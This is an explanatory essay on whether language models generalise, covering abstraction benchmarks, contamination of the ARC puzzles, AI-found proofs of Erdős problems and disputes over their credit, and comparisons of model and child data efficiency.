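φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

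The three ρ values are the shares of correct answers that are rules, lists of positions and copies. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well answers of the corresponding kind compress the sequence.

| System | Its answers | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | Compressed rules | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | All lists of positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% rules, 14% lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
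| Mistral | All copies | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | All wrong | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that newer models have got worse at abstraction while improving on tests designed for people. The zeros are weak evidence for this, because a model that attempts a rule and gets one digit wrong scores lower on this test than one that just copies the sequence. GPT-5.2 can certainly copy a short sequence, which would have matched Mistral's score, so it presumably tried something else.

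The scoring has a deeper problem, because it gives a copied sequence at most a hundredth of a point even when copying is the right answer. The researchers divide binary sequences into ones with a recursive structure and random ones, and a truly random sequence has no rule shorter than itself. The researchers' own method gets the perfect score. It looks up short programs in a table computed in advance, and they say it excels "by design". They also don't expect people to do well on the test, so failing it can't show that language models are less general than people.

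A more useful comparison in the paper is between scores with and without sequences of ordinary integers, which are common in textbooks and online. The models did much better when the test included them. The researchers attributed the difference to remembered formulas and left these sequences out of the main score. We would expect this result if performance depends on how often similar material appeared in training. But the main score is a poor summary of what the models can do, because it excludes the sequences they handle best.

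Despite the scores, Zenil is not wholly dismissive of language models. He told Nautilus that "the deep-learning school is more right than I believed at the beginning", and that language models can do some very basic abstract reasoning. He adds that the systems behind recent mathematical results combine language models with symbolic tools, as he had long recommended.

### What happened with the ARC puzzles?

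Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to make memorisation useless. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations.

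For years, making language models larger did little to improve their scores on ARC's grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this is because base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. A base model asked for the answer straight away must start filling in the grid before it has tested any rule, and nothing makes it go back if it starts with the wrong idea.

Two methods improved language models' results on the ARC puzzles by using more computation on each puzzle. One adjusted a model's weights on the puzzle's own examples and reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. The other let a reasoning model write at length before answering, so that it could test a rule such as "mirror the shape" against the second example and try another if it failed. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the breakthrough with this second method, and the ARC Prize Foundation accepted that systems based on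 language models had begun to show some ability to solve problems that were new to them.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out, and they take people about five minutes on average. Tests with more than 400 untrained people established that every puzzle was solvable. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, using a small model that trained on artificially generated puzzles and adjusted its weights during the test. Commercial reasoning models have since improved so much that the foundation now cites their progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that they "excel at reasoning".

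The same report warns against taking these scores at face value. The hidden puzzles differ from the public ones, but they belong to the same family. A developer could exploit this with a simple loop:

1. Ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Use a program to check the solutions.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and start again.

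After millions of rounds, almost any hidden puzzle would resemble one the model had practised. The foundation calls this dense sampling and believes it has happened with both sets, whether or not developers intended it.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. Nothing about the digits suggests these colours, so the model must have recognised the format from its training data.

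This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not that it included millions of similar puzzles. The public puzzles and their colour scheme had been online since 2019, so an ordinary collection of web text could have included them. Knowing the colours also doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. The foundation's suspicion is reasonable because developers had the means and a motive to train on such puzzles, but only they know what they trained on. The foundation now recommends that hidden tests differ in kind from any public examples, and it designed ARC-AGI-3 partly for that reason.

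### Telling coverage from generalisation

A family of grid puzzles could be built from 30 basic operations, such as mirroring a shape or filling an enclosed area. If operations can repeat, there are 27,000 possible three-step sequences, so three million generated puzzles could include each sequence about a hundred times. A model trained on them could do well on hidden three-step puzzles just by recognising the sequence. A model that had learned each operation separately and could combine them would get the same score.

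Ten-step puzzles would show whether the model generalises or relies on familiar sequences. There are about 590 trillion sequences of ten operations, far too many to cover in training, so a model trained only on three-step puzzles would have to combine operations in ways it had never seen. We should again allow for small mistakes, since a model that gets each operation right 98% of the time should solve about 94% of three-step puzzles and 82% of ten-step ones. A score of 80% on the ten-step puzzles would therefore be good evidence that the model generalises. If it scored 20%, small mistakes could not explain the shortfall, and we should suspect that it had relied on familiar sequences.

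The same reasoning applies to tasks that differ from the training data in ways other than length. Researchers can leave a whole kind of problem out of the training data and see whether the model can still solve it, as Li and colleagues did when they removed every Othello game with a particular opening. This test requires control over training, which outsiders have only for open models such as Olmo 3, and retraining a large model is expensive.

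The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Leading models now cope well with new names, new wording and irrelevant facts, so it is no longer true that a small change to a familiar question usually defeats them. It is harder to say how far their skill extends beyond familiar kinds of problem. A developer could settle much of this question by publishing which kinds of task a model had practised and letting outsiders test it on others.

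## Have language models produced new and correct ideas?

If language models can only reproduce what is in their training data, they should never discover anything. In late 2025 one sceptic asked why the trillions of tokens these models had generated contained no new and correct idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. The sceptic doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would produce one.

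This was a fair challenge at the time. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). But GPT-5 had only found solutions already in print, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

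"Novel" can mean at least four things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- A new string is a piece of text that nobody has written before.
- A new combination joins known ideas that nobody had put together.
- A new verified result is a claim that nobody had established before and that others have since checked.
- A new question or concept changes what other people work on or how they think about it.

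Almost any long reply from a chatbot is a new string of words. New combinations are nearly as easy to produce, since anyone can ask for a sonnet about drainage law, but most of them are worthless. The sceptic was asking for verified results that were both correct and previously unknown, and Weil's ten solutions were already known.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 divides 12. Erdős gave every primitive set a score, which adds up one term for each number n in the set:

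Σ 1/(n log n)

The set {4, 6, 9} scores about 0.32. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that a primitive set's score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, tried to prove this one but got stuck.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing its history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, recognised that the answer might be important and alerted experts. Lichtman called the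 raw proof "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to understand it. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. A version has since passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

The method, which Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, went on to develop, uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The idea is roughly as follows:

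1. Walk upwards through the whole numbers, multiplying the current number at each step by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime.
2. Each number the walk visits divides all the later ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
3. The chances of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1.
4. Set the odds of each step so that the chance of visiting a large number n is about 1/(n log n). The chances then add up to roughly the set's score, so the score can't be much more than 1.

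The proof used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model had therefore found a new combination that led to a new, verified result.

It may also have found something close to a new concept. The same method settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of the theorem in Lichtman's thesis. Tao called the method a new way to think about large numbers, but said that "the jury is still out" on its long-term significance.

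A month later an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that the disproof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques were used to solve other important problems within days. The sceptic asked for only one case, so these two are enough to answer the question as posed.

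### How often do models succeed?

Famous successes don't show how often models succeed, because companies rarely say how many problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tried to measure the success rate. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most significant and difficult of the 652 unsolved problems in his catalogue, and he chose 68. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It had one attempt at each problem, with limits of 72 hours and $300 of computing. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet.

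A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving problem 74 with a counterexample and proving problem 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

A model can have good ideas and still score zero, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive an earlier result that Lean's library didn't contain. Bloom also deliberately chose hard problems, so 2 out of 68 is weak evidence of how models would do on easier open problems.

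Epoch concluded that breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon", but the "fairly uncommon" part soon became outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the ratio isn't quite a success rate. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time each.

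About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, a computer has checked roughly 156 results, leaving 216 unchecked. OpenAI warned that the unchecked ones could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

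OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence about the final error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day.

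Epoch's list is probably the best outside evidence for the release. Bloom chose its problems before OpenAI published anything, so the company could not have picked an easy set. Human checking of the harder papers has been slow. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said in November that this result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Nobody had yet verified it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

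A Lean check has limits too, because it establishes only that a proof is valid for the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. In September OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably still a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

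Even if the Lean code is sound, a company can overstate what it proves. OpenAI later said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean code with the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. In the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that OpenAI overstated the result, because the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that the model had proved. His objection does not depend on an error in the proof.

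### Whose ideas were they?

As the proofs improved, more of the criticism was about where the ideas came from. In August OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra and said no one had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without proper citation.

The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the model had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in a completely different way from the two mathematicians. But OpenAI's solution to the full problem did use a method similar to theirs, as Scientific American reported.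 This is strong evidence of originality if the model found the method independently, but if someone told it which method to try, it did a great deal of hard work on another person's idea. Outsiders can't tell from the proof alone which happened.

The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the discovery was not Claude's alone, though Claude may still have added something useful and Anthropic's description of the enzymes may be accurate. Determining what Claude contributed would require comparing what the group told it with what it produced in response.

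These disputes don't affect problem 1196 in the same way. Price didn't know enough to suggest a method, and the experts who had studied the problem for years had all started with a different approach.

### Research that no program can check

Agents do less well when they have to decide for themselves what makes a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

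This is a good kind of test, because the agents could not have found the answers in published work and the judges knew the subject well. But there were only two case studies, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the result fits the other evidence, in which nearly all the firm successes are in mathematics.

Models may be better at mathematics than at open-ended research, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answer. But success is also easiest to recognise in mathematics. Across all of Epoch's runs, Astra made 172 attempts at problems it never solved, and a computer could reject all of them without an expert reading them. If a model produced 172 bad theories about the causes of a war and one good one, historians would have to read them all and might not agree on which was good.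 So the lack of comparable successes in history or economics is weaker evidence of inability than it appears, though it isn't evidence of ability either.

### Could any result count against "remix"?

Bender's reading of "stochastic" always allowed for new output, so someone who defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" can call a new theorem a recombination of old mathematics.

If "remix" covers any new arrangement of existing ideas, no theorem could show that a language model does more than remix, but by that definition Lichtman's thesis was a remix too. In November Alpöge said that he had used Claude to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru reports that researchers have verified the proof but doesn't name them, so the claim needs better confirmation. Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, called the purported proof largely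 a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. She may well be right, but almost every human proof also rests on structures that other people built.

A more specific version of the remix account is that models produce whatever their training text makes likely. This version can be tested, and problem 1196 is evidence against it. Everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, so a model following the usual pattern should have begun with them too, but the model opened differently. Luck might explain one unusual opening, but it is a poor explanation for a complete proof. It is an even worse explanation for Astra's results on problem 74, which nobody had solved before and which Astra solved in all six of its attempts.

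A defender could reply that a reasoning model's probabilities also reflect its reinforcement learning, so the model may favour words that are unlikely in its training text. This is true, but it abandons the prediction, because any system that chooses its words by learned probabilities would then count as a remixer, whatever it discovered.

The strongest remaining version of the objection is that models can answer questions but can't come up with important new ones. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, it will take time to find out whether the questions are important, because other people have to work on them first.

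Researchers could test this more directly by training a model only on text written before an important concept existed, then giving it the problems that led people to develop that concept. If the model came up with the concept and used it to solve the problems, calling its work a "remix" would be no more accurate than calling the original human work one. But old text is scarce, so the model would probably be much weaker than today's models, and its failure would prove little.

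## How much more data do models need than people?

A machine can prove new theorems and still learn slowly. Yarrow Bouchard, the sceptic who asked why language models had never produced a new and correct idea, also makes a separate argument about learning speed in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly learned skills doesn't amount to it.

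Bouchard says that current AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people, and that more data can't make up the difference. There is little data for many skills. Psychotherapy sessions are private, for example, so few recordings exist. Most jobs also keep changing, and a system that needs huge amounts of practice can't keep up. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

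### The AlphaStar sum

Bouchard's main evidence about speed comes from AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind that plays StarCraft II. In this game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Bouchard writes that AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. For people, the essay deliberately overestimates. It imagines a professional who reaches the top at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth:

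35 years × 16/24 ≈ 23 years

60,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 2,600

The calculation counts 16 hours a day from birth, which is roughly every waking hour. It therefore leaves out only what a person inherited, and already includes the time they spent learning skills elsewhere that help with StarCraft, such as reading, using a mouse and knowing what an army is for.

The 60,000-year figure for the machine is less secure, because neither DeepMind's announcement nor its full paper gives it. The announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that each agent, or separately trained player, experienced up to 200 years of play. That early version beat two professionals 5–0, but it played only one of the game's three races on a single map, and it didn't have to move a camera to see its units.

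A later version reached Grandmaster under tighter restrictions. According to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind trained 12 agents side by side for 44 days. Each agent's training processed about 50,000 steps a second, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of play on average. That allows a rough estimate for one agent:

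50,000 × 0.37 × 44 days ≈ 2,200 years

The system used its recorded play twice, so the agent may have had only about 1,100 years of distinct experience. The table compares these figures with the playing time of Bouchard's imaginary professional and of a more realistic one, who has practised eight hours a day for ten years, or about 3.3 years of continuous play.

| AlphaStar's experience | Years of play | Ratio to 23 years | Ratio to 3.3 years |
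|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 18,000 |
| All 12 agents, later version | 13,000–27,000 | 570–1,150 | 4,000–8,000 |
| One agent, later version | 1,100–2,200 | 50–100 | 330–670 |
| One agent, January 2019 | up to 200 | up to 9 | up to 60 |

The fairest comparison is probably between one AlphaStar agent and one person. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that hundreds of versions of the program played one another, so each agent learned from opponents that had also practised. That is a reason to count all the agents' practice, but a professional's opponents have practised too, and nobody adds their hours to the professional's. Even a single agent needed far more practice than a person, though Bouchard's assumption of a lifetime of play brings the ratio down to between 50 and 100.

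The ratio also depends on how the machine learns. Before AlphaStar played against itself, it learned to imitate the moves in 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. If a game lasts ten minutes, those recordings contain about 18 years of play, which is less than Bouchard's figure for the professional. Each agent then needed more than a thousand years of play to reach the top 0.2%. Learning from good examples took far less play than learning from wins and losses, although the last gains in rank are also the hardest.

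Bouchard adds that a strong player would work out how to beat AlphaStar over a hundred games, because the program doesn't learn between them. This is plausible, and Vinyals and colleagues say their tests did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit the program in repeated play. Bouchard also repeats a conjecture that this is why AlphaStar's results levelled off, which is harder to believe because the final version played only 30 ranked games with each race, under anonymous names.

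AlphaStar is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a single game was very inefficient in 2019. It is weaker evidence about language models, which may have trained on thousands of pages of StarCraft strategy before they play a game.

### Counting words

Children hear 100,000 to one million words a month, and at most about 30–40 million by age three, according to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total at under 100 million by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same underlying study and gets 100 million to one billion. One billion looks too high for speech alone, since even a million words a month adds up to only 156 million in 13 years, but a keen reader would meet many more words in print.

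The language model Olmo 3 trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens over its three pretraining stages. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so that is roughly 4.3 trillion words. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) gives a figure of about 10 trillion words for Meta's Llama.

| Child | Words heard | Olmo 3's ratio | Llama's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3, upper limit | 40 million | 110,000 | 250,000 |
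| Age 13, usual upper limit | 100 million | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Age 13, highest estimate | 1 billion | 4,300 | 10,000 |

Even on the estimate most favourable to the model, it reads thousands of times as many words as a child hears. But it also learns much more than a child does. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows some school subjects, whereas Olmo 3's training covered academic papers, mathematics and programming. The ratio would fairly measure efficiency only if both ended up with the same knowledge.

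### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun has argued that the comparison reverses if we count everything a child sees. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model takes in as text. For a rough calculation, suppose that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, or about one per nerve fibre. The child has then received about 115 trillion bytes, five times the 23 trillion in Olmo 3's training text at four bytes per token. The rate for the optic nerves is uncertain, and a rate ten times higher would make the ratio 50.

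LeCun's estimate shows that words are a small part of a child's experience, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing, while a page of a physics textbook may summarise centuries of work in a few thousand bytes. Children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be essential for learning language from so few words. They do have sound, touch and people to talk to, which a model trained on text lacks.

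The two ways of counting suggest different remedies. If children learn more from each word, developers need a better learning method. If children learn language easily because they already know a lot about the world from their senses, training on video and physical experience might help. Bouchard thinks the second remedy is also out of reach for now, because AI models can't yet learn from video as effectively as from text.

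### What more data buys

Researchers have found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as its training data grow. Frank gives the usual formula, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + B/D^β

L is the average loss, D is the amount of training data, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to experimental results. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody could predict every word of a text. More data can therefore reduce only the excess, B/D^β.

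If β = 0.3, ten times as much data cuts the excess roughly in half, and a hundred times as much cuts it to about a quarter. Going from a child's 100 million words to Olmo 3's 4.3 trillion would leave about one twenty-fifth of it. The excess keeps shrinking, but each halving takes about ten times as much data as the one before. Udandarao and colleagues found that image models needed similarly large increases in how often they saw a concept to keep improving on it.

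A scaling law partly supports Bouchard, since it implies that adding data is an inefficient way to improve a model. But its constants are specific to one training method and one kind of text, and a better method could change them. The law also describes how well a model predicts text on average, which can improve without a similar gain in a particular skill.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) shows this last point in a small experiment. It trained models on 100,000 words of speech recorded around children, which is at most a month's worth by Frank's estimate. Drawing the same number of words from more children made the models better at predicting new speech from the whole group, but their scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend. Mixing the sources probably exposed the models to more topics and vocabulary, which would help with prediction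 but not necessarily with sentence structure.

### Training on a child's share

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to build good language models using only about as many words of text as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). The competition aims to make training cheaper and to learn how children acquire language. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a fourth round, with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

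The challenge limits the number of words more effectively than it controls their content. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what a child might encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Another track has let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. The word limit doesn't count the larger model's own training, which is the same problem that AlphaStar's opponents raise.

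*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* says that models trained on child-sized amounts of data fall short of children's command of language. The evidence it cites dates from 2021, before the competition began, so it doesn't show how good the best recent entries are.

Frank compared the course of learning instead of the final result. He analysed checklists from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The parents had repeatedly marked the words their child could say. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills as the child gains experience, and an exponent, κ, describes whether later experience counts for more. If κ is 1, every hour counts the same, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word.

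Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of the child saying a given word by about 1,550. Suppose the odds of a child saying "spoon" at 12 months are 1 to 100. At 24 months, the child would have a 2% chance of saying it if κ were 1, and a 94% chance if κ were 10.6. Frank gives the example of a toddler who hears "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

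He then trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. The networks' κ values clustered around 1. Each proportional increase in data removed the same share of the excess loss, as a scaling law predicts. Unlike the children's returns, the networks' returns did not grow as they learned.

This is the best evidence here that the number and kind of words don't explain the whole gap, since the networks trained on the kind of speech that children hear, in about the amount a three-year-old has heard. It doesn't isolate the learning method, though, because children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow. They also get better at speaking, which affects results from a checklist of words they say. Frank acknowledges these limits and says that his results rest on statistical fit instead of a controlled experiment. GPT-2 is also a small,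 old design. He notes that language models can develop the ability to learn from the context window, but typically only after training on far more data than a child receives.

### Why do people need less?

One common explanation for the gap is that evolution did much of the training before birth. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random weights. On this view, comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions leaves out most of the child's preparation.

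Evolution must account for part of the gap, but it can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while Olmo 3's 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. StarCraft and algebra are also far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone specifically for them. It more likely gave people good ways of learning and a tendency to notice useful things, such as faces, voices and moving objects. If so, this explanation is compatible with the idea that people have a better learning algorithm, because evolution would be how they got it.

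Another explanation is that children choose what to attend to. A toddler who already knows "dog" can ignore another dog and ask about the goat. In pretraining, a network processes whatever text comes next, even if it already predicts that text well. Choosing could save a lot of data, but putting the material in a better order doesn't seem to be enough. Frank reports that parents don't usually tailor their speech closely to a child's level, and that arranging children's language input by age or simplicity failed to improve language models. Unlike an order fixed in advance, however, a learner's own choices can respond to what it still doesn't know.

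The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik emphasise the role of experiment in children's learning. Henry Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* gives a sympathetic account of their view, in which children learn what causes what by exploring the world, whereas language models work with a record of what other people found out. The models get no direct feedback from the physical world as they learn. Children are therefore better at discovering new causal relationships, and language models are more like writing or libraries, which pass on knowledge people have already gained.

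A learner who can experiment may need less data than one who can only observe. If a child has only seen a toy light up when a red block and a blue block are on it together, a thousand more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which block matters. Removing one block might show this immediately. Much of children's play with toys and cutlery is probably useful for this reason.

But the ability to act can't be the whole explanation. Each AlphaStar agent acted and saw the results for more than a thousand years of play, and still learned slowly. AlphaStar chose its moves to win, though, whereas a child who is curious about a toy may choose the action that will teach the most. The explanation also fits base models better than recent systems, because reasoning models have trained on the results of their own attempts, and GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC-AGI-3's games by trying things and seeing what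 happened.

Conversation provides feedback too. A child who asks for juice and gets milk learns something about how to ask. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* suggests that such exchanges partly explain why children need less data than models. *Once Upon a Time* argues that small models may need feedback on a whole piece of writing as well as on each word they predict.

The remaining explanation is that today's training algorithms learn less from the same experience than a brain does. Sutskever suspects a version of this, that people have a better principle of learning. Frank's results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a combination of maturing brains, useful senses and well-chosen experiments. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give a network something close to a child's whole experience, including the chance to act, and see how much of the gap remained.

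### The first training run and the next task

All these ratios count everything the learner has experienced so far. Bouchard's conclusion about jobs depends instead on how much additional data a system needs to learn something new.

Bouchard asks how a system that needs at least a thousand times as much data as a person could become a competent therapist when recordings of therapy sessions are so scarce. But a human trainee can learn from a small number of sessions because they have already spent decades talking to people. A trained language model also starts with some preparation, from textbooks, case studies and many accounts of people's troubles. It may still need far more sessions than the trainee, but we can't work out how many by comparing the number of words in its pretraining with the number a person encounters.

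Suppose two models have each read four trillion words. To learn a new office procedure, one needs only the 50,000-word manual that a person would use, while the other needs 50 million words of examples, a thousand times as much. Both look equally inefficient next to a child, because their initial training used far more text than any later learning. But Bouchard's argument would apply only to the second model. AlphaStar and Frank's small networks can't show which of the two is more like today's language models, because neither began with broad training that it could apply to a new task.

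## How quickly can a model learn an unfamiliar task within one session?

To judge how well a deployed model would handle a new job, we have to know how much instruction or practice it needs in its context window, compared with a person new to the task.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues tested it with and without worked examples in the prompt. It got about a third of three-digit additions right without examples and about 80% with them. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from examples. But many patterns hold only within one document, such as a character's surname or the layout of a table, so a network that picks them up as it processes the text will predict the rest of the document better.

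Researchers have worked out part of how this happens. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a design that contains many attention heads. These are small components that look back at earlier tokens and carry information forward from them. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a kind they called induction heads. Suppose the text so far is "blick dax wug blick", and treat each invented word as one token. An induction head predicts "dax" as follows:

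1. When the network reads "dax", a head in an early layer looks one token back and marks "dax" as having followed "blick".
2. When the network reaches the second "blick", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token with that mark and finds "dax".
3. The induction head copies "dax" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The network learned a procedure that works on any repeated sequence, since it can't have learned in training that "dax" follows "blick". Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads greatly impaired in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was only indirect. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported that larger models rely more on other heads, which compute a compact summary of the task that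 the examples demonstrate. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training.

Two broader accounts try to explain how a model gets from examples to a rule. One is that it carries out something like training inside its activations. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks what goes with 3. A learner could guess that the rule is y = wx, start with w = 0 and take one training step of size η to reduce its squared error:

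w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

With w = 2, the answer is 6. The same prediction can be written without w, as η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx), where the learner multiplies the new input x by each earlier input and uses the products to weight the earlier outputs. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a simple attention head can do exactly this, and found that small transformers trained on such problems computed something very similar.

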